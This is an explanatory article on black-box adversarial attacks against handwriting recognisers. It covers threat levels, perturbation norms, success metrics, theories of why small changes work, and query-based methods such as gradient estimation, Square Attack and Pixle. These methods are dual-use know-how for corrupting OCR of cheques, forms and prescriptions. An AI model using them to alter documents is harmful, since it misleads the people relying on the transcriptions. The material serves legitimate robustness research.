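# Black-box adversarial attacks on handwriting recognition

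## How handwriting is recognised and what an outside attacker can see

Handwriting recognition converts handwriting into text that a computer can store and search. It is a branch of optical character recognition (OCR), which also covers print. An adversarial attack on a recogniser deliberately alters the writing, usually slightly, so that the software outputs the wrong text while a person still reads the right one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can work out such alterations from its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its gradients (which measure how a slight change in each pixel affects the output). A black-box attacker has neither and does not know the model's architecture. They can only submit writing to the system and study its output, or build the alteration on another model and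 hope that it also works on the target.

How much harm a misreading does depends on how the text is used. A wrong letter in a digitised diary does little harm. But Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, list cheques, invoices, passports and licence plates among the things recognition software reads, and a wrong character in one of these can mean the wrong sum or the wrong person. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, tested models on handwritten Indian prescriptions and split the score into four parts, because an invented drug and a misread dose carry different clinical risks. Errors also matter in exam marking. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, note that the June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act classed software that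 assesses students as high-risk and required high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Often no person checks the text before it is used. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, point out that OCR output now feeds databases, search systems and AI agents.

### One word on its way through a recogniser

Beerens and Higham divide the recognition of a handwritten word, such as "not" on a paper form, into acquisition, pre-processing, segmentation, feature extraction, classification and post-processing.

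Acquisition, the scan or photograph, turns the paper into a grid of pixels, each with a brightness, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pre-processing then removes what carries no information, such as the form's ruled lines and the tint of the paper. This step usually includes binarisation, in which the software sets a threshold, say 0.5, and changes every darker pixel to 0 and every lighter one to 1. *Handwritten Text Recognition*, a survey by Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025), describes how older systems then normalised the word. They levelled sloping lines, straightened slanted letters, smoothed the strokes and scaled the result to a standard size, to make one person's "not" resemble another's. An outside attacker can neither see these steps nor switch them off, so an alteration has to survive whatever cleaning the software applies.

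Segmentation cuts the word into n, o and t. With separate capitals, the software can cut at the gaps. Joined-up writing has no gaps, and the problem becomes circular, since the software has to separate the letters to recognise them, but where to cut depends on which letters they are.

Feature extraction reduces each piece to measurements of its contours, loops and strokes. The classifier compares these with what it has learned about each letter and gives each letter a score. For the last piece of "not", the scores might be 0.81 for t, 0.12 for l and 0.04 for f, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other letters. The classifier then picks the letter with the highest score, in this case t.

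Post-processing then takes into account how likely the recognised text is in the language. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues write the whole task as a search for the text y that maximises P(x | y) × P(y), where x is the image. P(x | y) measures how well a text accounts for the ink, and P(y) measures how likely that text is in the language, regardless of the ink. If a badly crossed t scores as an f, the letters spell "nof", but the low P(y) of "nof" shifts the result back to "not". A dictionary doesn't protect against an attack that turns "not" into "now", because both are valid words.

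### Kinds of recogniser

Current models learn most of these steps from examples, and they differ in how much of the page they take in at once.

The simplest recogniser is a convolutional network that classifies single characters. It passes small learned filters over the image. Early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into curves and whole shapes, and the last layer gives one score per character. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four compact networks of this kind, each with 1.2 to 2.5 million parameters and small enough to run on a phone. Experiments on such models need little computing power, and each answer is either right or wrong. But the model receives a letter that has already been cut out, with no neighbouring letters and no dictionary to correct a mistake. A result on isolated characters is therefore weak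 evidence by itself about software that transcribes a full line.

Recurrent networks treat the image of a whole line as a row of narrow columns and carry information from one column to the next. The usual way to match columns to letters is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At every column the network assigns a probability to each character and to a blank. CTC merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so "nn-oo-t" and "n-o-ttt" both become "not", where the hyphen stands for a blank. The blank also keeps double letters apart, so "too" needs one between its two o's. CTC calculates the probability of "not" by multiplying the column probabilities along each sequence that collapses to it and adding the results. Nobody has to cut the word into letters first, which removes the circular problem of joined-up writing. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues say that recurrent networks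 with CTC led the field for decades. According to Sun and colleagues, a weakness of CTC is that it treats the output characters as independent of each other, so it makes no use of language unless the designer adds a language model.

Transformers relate all parts of an input to each other at once. *TrOCR* (2021) introduced the one that matters most for attacks on handwriting. The model resizes the picture of a text line to 384 × 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. An encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a decoder then writes the text one word piece (a short word or a common fragment of one) at a time. Each choice depends on the image and the pieces already written, so an error early in the line can alter what follows. *Transformer-based HTR for Historical Documents* (2022) lists character error rates of 3.42% and 2.89% for the two larger versions on IAM, a standard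 collection of handwritten English. The character error rate (CER) is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the true text.

The newest recognisers are vision-language models, which take an image together with a written instruction and can transcribe a full page at once. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) ranked six systems on handwritten Urdu. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest CER, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both beat a specialised Urdu recogniser, although the testers gave them no extra training in Urdu. That recogniser had been trained on printed text, which makes the result less surprising, and the testers could not rule out that the commercial models had seen the test images in training. Handwriting is still hard for these models. In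 *WildHandBench* (2026), which mixes free text, tables and formulas, the best of 18 models scored 71.85%.

Vision-language models also make different kinds of errors from a classifier. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that these models could achieve good error rates and still produce plausible text that had no basis on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested for this directly by changing about 5% of the characters in a text, rendering it as an image and comparing each model's output with the altered text, so that a silent correction counted as an error. Because a model of this type can produce a wrong transcription without any attacker, an attack experiment has to compare its output on the page altered by the attack with its output on the original.

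### Offline and online handwriting

The input discussed so far, an image of writing, is called offline handwriting. Online handwriting is a recording of a pen's movement on a tablet or screen, stored as a sequence of pen-tip positions, sometimes with pressure and tilt. Software can turn online handwriting into an image by drawing the recorded path. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues note that the reverse is not possible, because the image does not preserve the order and direction of the strokes.

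Attackers alter different data depending on whether a recogniser is online or works from images. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) represents each letter or digit from one standard collection as 50 points, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. An attacker can move, add or remove points, but has no pixels to tint. Tamura and colleagues describe research on attacks against online recognisers as very limited, and most of the published evidence concerns images.

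### How small is a small change?

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original, for instance by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction as the attacker chooses. For handwriting, a person must also still read the altered image as the original text. A few dark pixels can close a c into an o, in which case "o" is the correct prediction.

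Asking people to read thousands of altered letters is slow, so most experimenters put a number in the reader's place. Three are common. L0 is the count of pixels that changed. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. Take a grid of nine pixels with a vertical black stroke down the middle, and alter it in two ways:

```
original      one pixel flipped    every pixel shifted by 0.1
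1  0  1       1  0  0              0.9  0.1  0.9
1  0  1       1  0  1              0.9  0.1  0.9
1  0  1       1  0  1              0.9  0.1  0.9
```

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The flipped pixel is much the smaller change by L0 but the larger one by the other two measures. Both rankings are valid, so reporting only one measure means choosing which kind of change counts as small. The perturbation budget is the limit an experimenter sets on one of these measures, such as "at most 10 pixels" or "no pixel by more than 0.1".

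In a black-and-white image, there is little choice of measure. Any changed pixel flips fully, so L-infinity is always 1, L2 is the square root of the number of flips, and only L0 is worth reporting. Binarising the grid with the shifted pixels at 0.5 would also restore the original, which is why some defences rely on binarisation.

Limits on how many pixels an attack may alter are hard to compare across datasets, because image sizes differ. El Khayati and colleagues used two collections of letters, one with images of 32 × 32 pixels and the other with images of 77 × 95 pixels. Ten altered pixels are about 1% of an image in the first and about 0.14% in the second.

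Beerens and Higham call these norms proxies for the visibility of an attack, but the proxies can fail. A black speck in the middle of white paper and a black pixel on the edge of a stroke both add 1 to L0, but the speck is easier to see. When Balkanski and colleagues allowed pixel flips only along the edges of strokes, their attack needed more flips but was harder to notice. The mismatch is worse in online handwriting, where Tamura and colleagues argue that tiny shifts in the pen positions cause a visible jitter that no hand would produce, even when every norm is small.

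### What comes back to the attacker

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers know something in between. The most important difference among black-box attackers is how much information they get back from a query, meaning one submitted input and the answer to it. The experiments on handwriting fall into four levels, shown here with an invented example of each reply.

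| Type of attack | What the target reveals |
|---|---|
| Score-based | The candidates with their confidence: t 0.81, l 0.12, f 0.04 |
| Decision-based | The chosen label alone: t |
| String-only | A transcription without confidence values: "may not" |
| Transfer, without queries | Nothing |

A score is the most useful reply. If altering one pixel lowers the confidence in "t" from 0.81 to 0.78, the attacker knows that the change helped, keeps it and tries another. With the label alone, the answer stays "t" until the changes are enough to flip it, so the attacker has to search for that point without knowing whether each change brings it closer.

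Sun and colleagues rank the string-only attacker lower still, because a label comes from a known, finite list while a transcription can be any text of any length. That ranking is open to dispute. A label either changes or stays the same, but the transcription of a page can get worse one word at a time. Sun and colleagues' own attack relies on these gradual changes, since it scores each reply by its overlap with the original transcription. The string may well be more informative than a label when the input is a page, though it is hardly more so for a single short word.

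An attacker who gets nothing back from the target needs a surrogate, a model of their own on which to build the adversarial example before submitting it to the target. In the version of this transfer attack that Tamura and colleagues tested, the attacker has one attempt and no feedback, though some transfer attackers query the target beforehand and train the surrogate on its replies. Tamura and colleagues trained the surrogate and the targets on the same collections of handwriting. NIST lists access to data distributed like the target's training data among the typical grey-box assumptions. An outsider attacking a commercial product will rarely have such data, so laboratory transfer rates may overstate how well the attack works.

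The realistic level depends on the product. Tamura and colleagues say that commercial handwriting services typically return only the final answer. Exceptions include the cheque-reading software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed, which gave confidence values for its few most likely amounts.

### Goals and success rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. In an example from Beerens and Higham, one of them wrote out "A robot may not injure a human being", scanned it and added a perturbation too faint to notice. The smallest version of TrOCR then returned "A robot may now injure a human being". They computed the perturbation from the model's gradients, so this was a white-box attack and doesn't show that an outsider could do the same. It does show how a chosen error can pass as ordinary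 text, whereas random damage to a form tends to produce nonsense that a clerk or a consistency check can catch.

In the same sentence, one of the 36 characters, counting spaces, is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 1/36, or 2.8%. The largest TrOCR model has a slightly higher CER on unaltered handwriting. An average CER can therefore completely hide a successful targeted attack. The CER can also exceed 100%. If the true text is "not" and the model outputs "nothing", correcting the output takes four deletions, and dividing by the true text's three characters gives a CER of 133%.

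For single characters the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly read inputs that the attack causes to be misread. Take 1,000 images, with invented results. The model reads 950 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. Under attack, 190 of those 950 remain correct and 760 do not. The success rate is 760/950, or 80%. The 50 images that the model got wrong from the start stay out of the sum, since the attacker cannot take credit for them. The rates that El Khayati and colleagues report fit this formula. SqueezeNet, one of their networks, read 95.00% of a set of Arabic letters correctly before one of the attacks and 84.13% under it, and (95.00 − 84.13) / 95.00 gives 11.44%. (Working from two accuracies assumes that the attack never turns a wrong reading into a right one.)

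The formula works poorly on full pages. At a CER of 3%, a page of 1,000 characters contains about 30 errors before any attack, so almost no page counts as "first read correctly". Experimenters instead report the rise in CER, or count an attack as successful if the damage exceeds a chosen threshold.

Even for single letters, a success rate means little without the perturbation budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker can reach 100% by painting over the letter. Suppose two attacks reach 80% on images of 32 × 32 pixels, one by changing 5 pixels and the other by changing 500. Changing 500 pixels alters nearly half the image, so a person might misread it too, whereas success with 5 pixels reveals a weakness in the model.

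The number of queries matters as much, because a longer search usually succeeds more often and the experimenter decides when to stop it. Balkanski and colleagues note that queries to a paid service cost money, and Sun and colleagues also mention delays and rate limits. An attack that needs 20,000 queries per letter can have the same reported success rate as one that needs 200, but a service that blocks an account after 1,000 queries stops only the first.

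## Why small changes can make a recogniser misread a character

Researchers have not settled why a change that barely affects a human reader can alter a recogniser's answer. They have proved parts of the explanation and support other parts with measurements, but the claims about particular scripts are still conjecture.

### Many tiny changes that add up

The best-known explanation, given by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is that many small changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. They worked mainly with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. A simple model that separates 3s from 7s multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means 7. To get a 7 misread, an attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every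 pixel that has a negative weight, each by a small amount ε. These changes all lower the total, which falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels.

Suppose that m is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white (both values are invented). Changing one pixel by ε moves the total by only about 0.005, but changing all 784 can move it by 3.92. That is enough to lower the total for a 7 from 1.5 to −2.42, which reduces a logistic model's confidence from 82% to 8%.

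The direction of each change matters. If the same shifts went up or down at random, most would cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.14, because random sums grow with the square root of n. A recogniser can therefore read a grainy scan correctly and still fail on a much fainter pattern computed to mislead it. This cancellation also explains why training on random noise did so little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' networks. One network trained that way still misread 86.2% of their adversarial digits, against 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

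The argument is a proof for linear models, and measurements support it. A logistic model that confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases had an error rate of 99% once each pixel could change by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks also behave almost linearly around any given image, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. They tested this with their fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that treats the network as if it were linear. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error. With ε at 0.25, it produced the 89.4% error rate.

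The method's success is evidence for the hypothesis, but other explanations could predict it too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked the linearity assumption more directly by dividing the space around an image into the pieces on which a network is exactly linear. It reports that an adversarial image lies many pieces away from the original, and that the attack direction crosses more pieces than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong. The count rules out a single slope between the two images, but if the slope changes little from one piece to the next, small changes to the image still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

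*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear account as "currently generally accepted" but proposes an alternative. In their work on Arabic letters, El Khayati and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the complexity and nonlinearity of deep networks, the view that Goodfellow and colleagues set out to refute. The Arabic-letter experiments don't test either explanation.

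Linearity would also explain why transfer attacks work. If models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, a pattern that works against one model also works against the others. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier misread after an attack on the deep network. The two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When a much less linear model replaced the linear classifier, agreement was 54.3%. They acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

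### What changes in black and white

Binarisation removes the tiny changes that this argument relies on, so an attacker has to flip a few whole pixels instead of faintly shifting hundreds. In the invented model above, a flip moves the total by 0.05 on average, so cancelling a lead of 1.5 would take about 30 average flips, or fewer if the attacker can find the pixels with the largest weights.

Classifiers differ in how many pixel flips they can withstand. In their first theorem, Balkanski and colleagues proved that, for images with d pixels and m classes, some linear classifier has at least one image in every class that keeps its label under any d/4 − √(2d ln m)/2 flips. For ten classes of MNIST-sized images, that is about 166 flips, more than a fifth of the pixels.

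The proof uses an idea from error-correcting codes. Each class has a template, a random pattern of black and white pixels, and the classifier chooses the template that matches an image in the most places. Two random patterns of 784 pixels differ in about 392 places. By a probability argument, there is a set of ten templates in which every pair differs in more than 331 places. An attacker who starts from one template must flip at least half the pixels that separate it from another, about 166, before the label changes. But this robustness is for the template itself, which is random speckle that nobody would take for a letter.

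The second theorem covers typical images instead of the best one in each class, and its guarantee is far weaker. It shows that there is a two-class classifier for which a random image needs at least √d/8 flips on average, which is only 3.5 at MNIST's size. The classifier in the proof checks whether more than half of the pixels are white. The bound is loose, since the actual average for this classifier is about 12. The classifier would still be useless for reading, because handwriting is mostly blank paper and almost every letter would fall in the same class.

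The theorems prove that robust classifiers exist, so no attack can guarantee success within a few flips against every possible model. They don't cover the classifiers that training produces, and Balkanski and colleagues' own attack needed only a handful of flips against trained digit classifiers. The constructions are also relevant to the linearity debate, because both classifiers are linear, yet the templates in the first would also survive any grey-level shift below 0.5. A linear model is fragile only when the correct answer's lead is small compared with the weights an attacker can exploit.

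### Which pixels matter in one word

Balkanski and colleagues also measured how individual flips affect Tesseract, a popular open-source program that reads print. They started with an image of the word "idle" in Arial, flipped each pixel they were prepared to alter, and recorded how far Tesseract's confidence in "idle" fell. They then kept a flip that lowered it and measured again, and after five rounds Tesseract read the word as "die".

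Most of the pixel flips raised the recogniser's confidence in the right answer. Balkanski and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. An attacker therefore has to search for the flips that lower that confidence, because flipping pixels at random is likely to help the recogniser.

The pixels whose flip sharply lowered the confidence were spread unevenly over the word, and most had at least one neighbour that did the same. A pixel that did little damage in one round also often did little in the next. This persistence fits a roughly linear recogniser, because in an exactly linear model flipping one pixel would not change the effect of any other pixel on the score. It would fit many other kinds of recogniser too. The published maps show only one printed word in one program, so they give little support to any general claim about handwriting, where strokes vary in width and a letter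 never has the same outline twice.

### Binarised digits resist faint changes better than flips

If attacks work by adding up faint changes, binarising the input should prevent much of the damage. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that binarises each digit before reading it. They ran many white-box and black-box attacks, and counted a digit as misread if any attack succeeded within the limit on how much it could change the image. Without an attack, the ordinary network read 99.1% of the digits correctly and the binarising network read 98.5%.

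| Perturbation budget | Ordinary network, accuracy under attack | Binarising network, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No pixel changes by more than 0.3 (L-infinity) | 0% | 64% |
| At most 12 pixels change (L0) | 19% | 38% |
| L2 of at most 1.5 | 8% | 3% |

The gain is large in the first row because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move them across the threshold at 0.5. Grey pixels along the edges of strokes can still cross it, so the network loses some accuracy. Binarisation helps much less when the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, and it doesn't help at all under the L2 budget. Moving a pure white pixel to the threshold takes a change of only 0.5, and a budget of 1.5 allows nine such changes (9 × 0.5² = 1.5²).

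Accuracy also depended on how much of the network's output the attacker could see. Under the same L2 budget, an attack that used only the predicted label left the binarising network at 84% accuracy and the ordinary one at 21%. An attack that estimated gradients from the confidence scores reduced the binarising network's accuracy to 5%. Binarisation may hinder an attacker with limited feedback more than the combined result suggests.

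Several other experiments link the resistance to the digits' nearly black-and-white pixels. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues trained networks with a method that proves an upper limit on the error under any permitted change. The limit was 3.00% for digits rounded to pure black and white and 37.70% for the originals, which have grey edges. Blurring the digits made it even harder to train a robust network, although ordinary networks read the blurred digits about as well as before. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that networks trained on attacked digits learned thresholds in their first layer. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), adding thresholds by hand helped mainly on data that was already nearly binary.

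The reason pixel values matter this much is not fully clear. Ding and colleagues tested two possible explanations, and the difference in robustness remained in both tests. The first is that a pixel already at pure white can only get darker, which leaves the attacker less room, so they let the attack push pixels beyond the valid range. The second is that binarising moves the digits further apart from each other, so they rescaled the images to make the distances equal. The black-and-white digits were still more robust, at 98.6% against 91.3% for one blurred set.

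Thresholding can also make a recogniser miss changes that a person would notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a model that thresholds its input and so ignores any change in pixel value below about 0.5. People notice grey strokes that faint, and the paper shows digits that they read as a different number while the model confidently outputs the original one. A light pencil stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 would be an example on paper.

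### Are some scripts easier to attack?

Handwriting recognition might be unusually sensitive to small changes because a letter consists of few ink pixels, it stands on a plain background, and in some scripts a single dot distinguishes one letter from another.

The evidence on ink and background suggests the opposite, at least for faint changes. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared models trained on MNIST's handwritten digits with models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The digit models were more robust in three architectures, except in one comparison at the start of training, which showed no difference. Digits and photographs differ in many ways besides the background, so something else could explain the result.

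Ding and colleagues made a closer comparison using pictures of clothing, replacing each grey image with its outline. Like writing, the outlines are thin lines on an empty background. Networks trained to resist attack kept 65.3% accuracy under attack on the grey pictures and 86.6% on the outlines. However, the attack could change each pixel's grey level only by a limited amount, which favours pure black-and-white images. Accuracy might not be higher on the outlines under an attack that flips pixels. Such an attack would also be harder to hide on a plain background, where stray specks stand out.

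The Arabic letters for b, t and th share one body and differ only in the number and position of their dots. Suppose that images of two such letters differ in only six pixels. An image halfway between them differs from each by three pixels, and the recogniser has to give it some label. That label is wrong for at least one of the two letters, so flipping three pixels is enough to make the recogniser misread that letter. No training can remove this limit. But a person may not be able to read the halfway image either, and flips that complete or erase the dot change the letter itself. The argument therefore shows that letters this similar leave little margin for error, but not that recognisers fail before readers do. It applies equally to a Latin O and Q.

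El Khayati and colleagues list joined-up strokes, similar letters and dots among the things that make Arabic hard to recognise. They did not test whether any of these makes a recogniser easier to attack, and both of their datasets are in Arabic script. The same attack left SqueezeNet with 84.13% accuracy on one dataset and 0% on the other. Because results vary this much within one script, a high success rate on Arabic letters cannot be put down to the script.

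A script that is hard to read is not necessarily easy to attack. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (2018) reports that a small convolutional network read 99.06% of MNIST digits correctly and 95.12% of a matching set of cursive Japanese characters, but it reports no attacks on the network with either dataset. *Handwriting Recognition in Low-resource Scripts using Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the Bangla and Devanagari scripts "far more complex than Latin", but the "adversarial" in its title refers to a way of training a recogniser, not to an attack. In Ding and colleagues' work on clothing pictures, ordinary networks classified outlines less accurately than grey pictures (88.3% against 92.7%), yet the outlines were much easier to defend.

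No published experiment appears to attack two scripts with the same model and perturbation budget, so whether some scripts are more vulnerable than others is untested. A fair test would also have to match the image size, the number of classes and the amount of training data, and set the budget in proportion to the ink in each character. The Japanese dataset would be a convenient place to start, since its creators have already run the same models on it and on MNIST.

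## How an attack searches using only the model's answers

Without the gradients, an attacker has to work out whether to lighten or darken each pixel by submitting altered images and comparing the model's answers. Most of the methods come from research on photographs, and researchers later applied several of them to handwriting.

If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker computes one number from each set of scores and tries to lower it. A common choice is the right answer's lead, which is its confidence minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. For the handwritten t that scored 0.81 against 0.12 for l, the lead is 0.69. Once the lead falls below zero, the model misreads the letter.

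### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

The most direct approach is to measure what a white-box attacker would compute. The attacker raises one pixel by a small amount h and queries the model, lowers the same pixel by h and queries again, and divides the difference by 2h:

```
slope at pixel i  ≈  [ f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h
```

Here x is the image, f is the lead, and e_i is a change to pixel i alone. Suppose raising pixel i by 0.01 gives a lead of 0.692 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.688. The slope is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2, so darkening this pixel lowers the lead.

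This formula is the two-sided finite difference. A one-sided version compares the raised-pixel image with the original and needs about half as many queries, but its error shrinks only in proportion to h. The two-sided error shrinks in proportion to h² because curvature in f affects both probes equally and cancels in the subtraction.

The trouble is the cost. A letter of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 of them, so one estimate of the full gradient takes 2,048 queries, and an attack needs many steps. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values and needs 536,406 queries per step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, reduced this by choosing 128 pixels at random, spending 256 queries on them and moving only those. (The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses the values of a function but not its derivatives.)

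The untargeted attack always succeeded on MNIST's handwritten digits. Its average L2 change was 1.50, against 1.48 for the white-box attack it was modelled on, so the estimates were good enough to replace the real gradient. But one run could take 3,000 steps and 768,000 queries, and the attack repeated the run up to nine times per digit to find the best balance between a small change and a misreading.

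Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, altered all the pixels at once instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws q random patterns u_1 to u_q, in which the shift of every pixel comes from a bell curve. The attacker submits the image twice per pattern, once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. The estimate is the average of the patterns, each weighted by the slope measured along it:

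```
gradient  ≈  average over i of  [ f(x + h·u_i) − f(x − h·u_i) ] / 2h  ×  u_i
```

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall proposed in 1992, is a similar method that usually moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random. With q patterns, a step of either method takes 2q queries at any image size, so 50 patterns take 100 queries for a single letter or a full page.

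For a small h, the estimate equals the true gradient on average, but with few patterns most of it is noise. The squared length of the error averages (d + 1)/q times that of the gradient, where d is the number of pixels and q is the number of patterns. A step along the estimate therefore lowers the lead by roughly √(q / (q + d + 1)) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. With 50 patterns, that is 22% for a 32 × 32 letter and 0.7% for a page of a million pixels. Sun and colleagues, who use the same estimator in an attack that sees only a transcription, stress that a larger image does not require more queries per step, which is true, but it does make each step less effective.

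Random patterns also need many queries to give an accurate gradient. If the attacker uses 2,048 queries on 1,024 patterns, a step on the letter achieves 71% of the ideal, while probing every pixel with the same number of queries gives the gradient almost exactly. The method works because a poor estimate is often enough. Chen and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each slope and still works. Ilyas and colleagues also used only the signs. At each step they moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the estimated direction, then pulled back any pixel that had gone beyond the perturbation budget. Their targeted attack on a photograph classifier succeeded in 99.2% of cases with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel on images of that size.

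The size of h matters more outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.0001. An ordinary greyscale file stores 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so a shift that small vanishes when the attacker saves the image. A service that rounds its confidence values to two decimals would also hide the small change in confidence that the shift causes. Sun and colleagues chose a wider h so that the shifts would survive rounding and JPEG compression, but a wider h gives the average slope over a larger region, which may differ from the slope at the image.

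*NATTACK* (2019) found that estimation with NES worked better on some networks than on others, and suggested that the estimates become unstable when a network's output changes unevenly. Binarisation is an extreme case because it erases faint probes, but estimation from scores still defeated the binarising network that Schott and colleagues tested.

### Random search with squares

Random search needs no gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if it helps and otherwise discards it. How well this works depends on the proposals. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed squares. With a budget of ε per pixel, the attack runs as follows:

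1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each lighter or darker than the original by ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set all its pixels to ε above their original values, or all to ε below.
3. Query the model. If the lead is lower than the best so far, keep the square. If not, undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the model misreads the image or the queries run out.

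The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. For photographs, they start at 5% of the image's area. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 queries, and three more times after that. On a 32 × 32 letter, the same schedule would give sides of 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels. The attack finds a rough solution quickly with large squares and refines it with small ones, much as a gradient method starts with long steps and shortens them.

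Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the filters in these networks are small squares. A change affects a filter most when it covers the whole area under the filter. A 4 × 4 block of pixels fully covers four positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 2 × 8 strip, which has the same number of pixels, covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on one photograph classifier. Their attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. With squares, it needed 91 when it started from random noise instead of stripes.

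With ε at 0.05, attacks on three photograph classifiers took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the classifier, and at most 0.3% of them failed. For one classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone made it misclassify at least half of the images before any search began.

The attack also works on handwritten digits. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on a network trained to resist attacks, with ε at 0.3, and reduced its accuracy to 88.25%. The best white-box attack had reduced it to 88.13%. But they used up to a million queries per digit, in 50 runs of up to 20,000, which is far more than most services would allow.

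A second test on the same type of network shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. Under an L2 budget of 2.5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, accuracy was 94.9% against the black-box attack SignHunter and 2.4% against a version of Square Attack. A white-box attack with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%. The network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, a problem known as gradient masking. Square Attack avoids this problem because its random search doesn't use gradients.

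White paper can't get any lighter, so a "lighter" square there only erases darker marks from earlier steps. The attack therefore amounts to painting and erasing faint grey squares. Binarisation removes these squares, like other faint changes, if the image is pure black and white and ε is below 0.5.

### Rearranging pixels

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) changes an image using only pixel values the image already contains. The attacker picks a small patch at random and copies each of its pixels to another place in the image, overwriting whatever was there. In the standard version, the destinations are also random. The attacker then queries the model and notes its confidence in the right answer.

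Square Attack accepts every improvement at once, whereas in Pixle the attacker tries up to 50 rearrangements from the same starting image, keeps only the one that lowers the confidence most, and begins the next round from there. If none of them lowers it, the image stays unchanged. With at most 100 rounds, the limit is 5,000 queries. Pomponi and colleagues also tested Pixle with immediate acceptance. On one classifier of small photographs, this succeeded in 94.3% of cases with up to 10,000 queries, against 98.2% for 100 rounds of keeping only the best rearrangement. They suggest that accepting an improvement early can lead the search into a dead end.

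The size of the patch trades queries against visible damage. On photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, all three patch sizes succeeded every time against one network:

| Side of patch | Average queries | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 314 | 6.9 |
| 3 pixels | 119 | 26.8 |
| 5 pixels | 78 | 51.6 |

Almost any pixel copied within a photograph differs from the one it replaces, but most copies within an image of a letter put white on white. For example, suppose 15% of the pixels are ink and the destinations are random. A copy then changes the colour in only 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of cases. Each of these changes is at full contrast and leaves a speck on the paper or a hole in a stroke.

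Success rates for Pixle and Square Attack can't be compared directly because the two attacks limit different things. Square Attack can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Pixle can change a pixel by any amount, and it keeps changing more pixels until the attack succeeds or the rounds run out. With 3 × 3 patches and 100 rounds, it could overwrite up to 900 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image.

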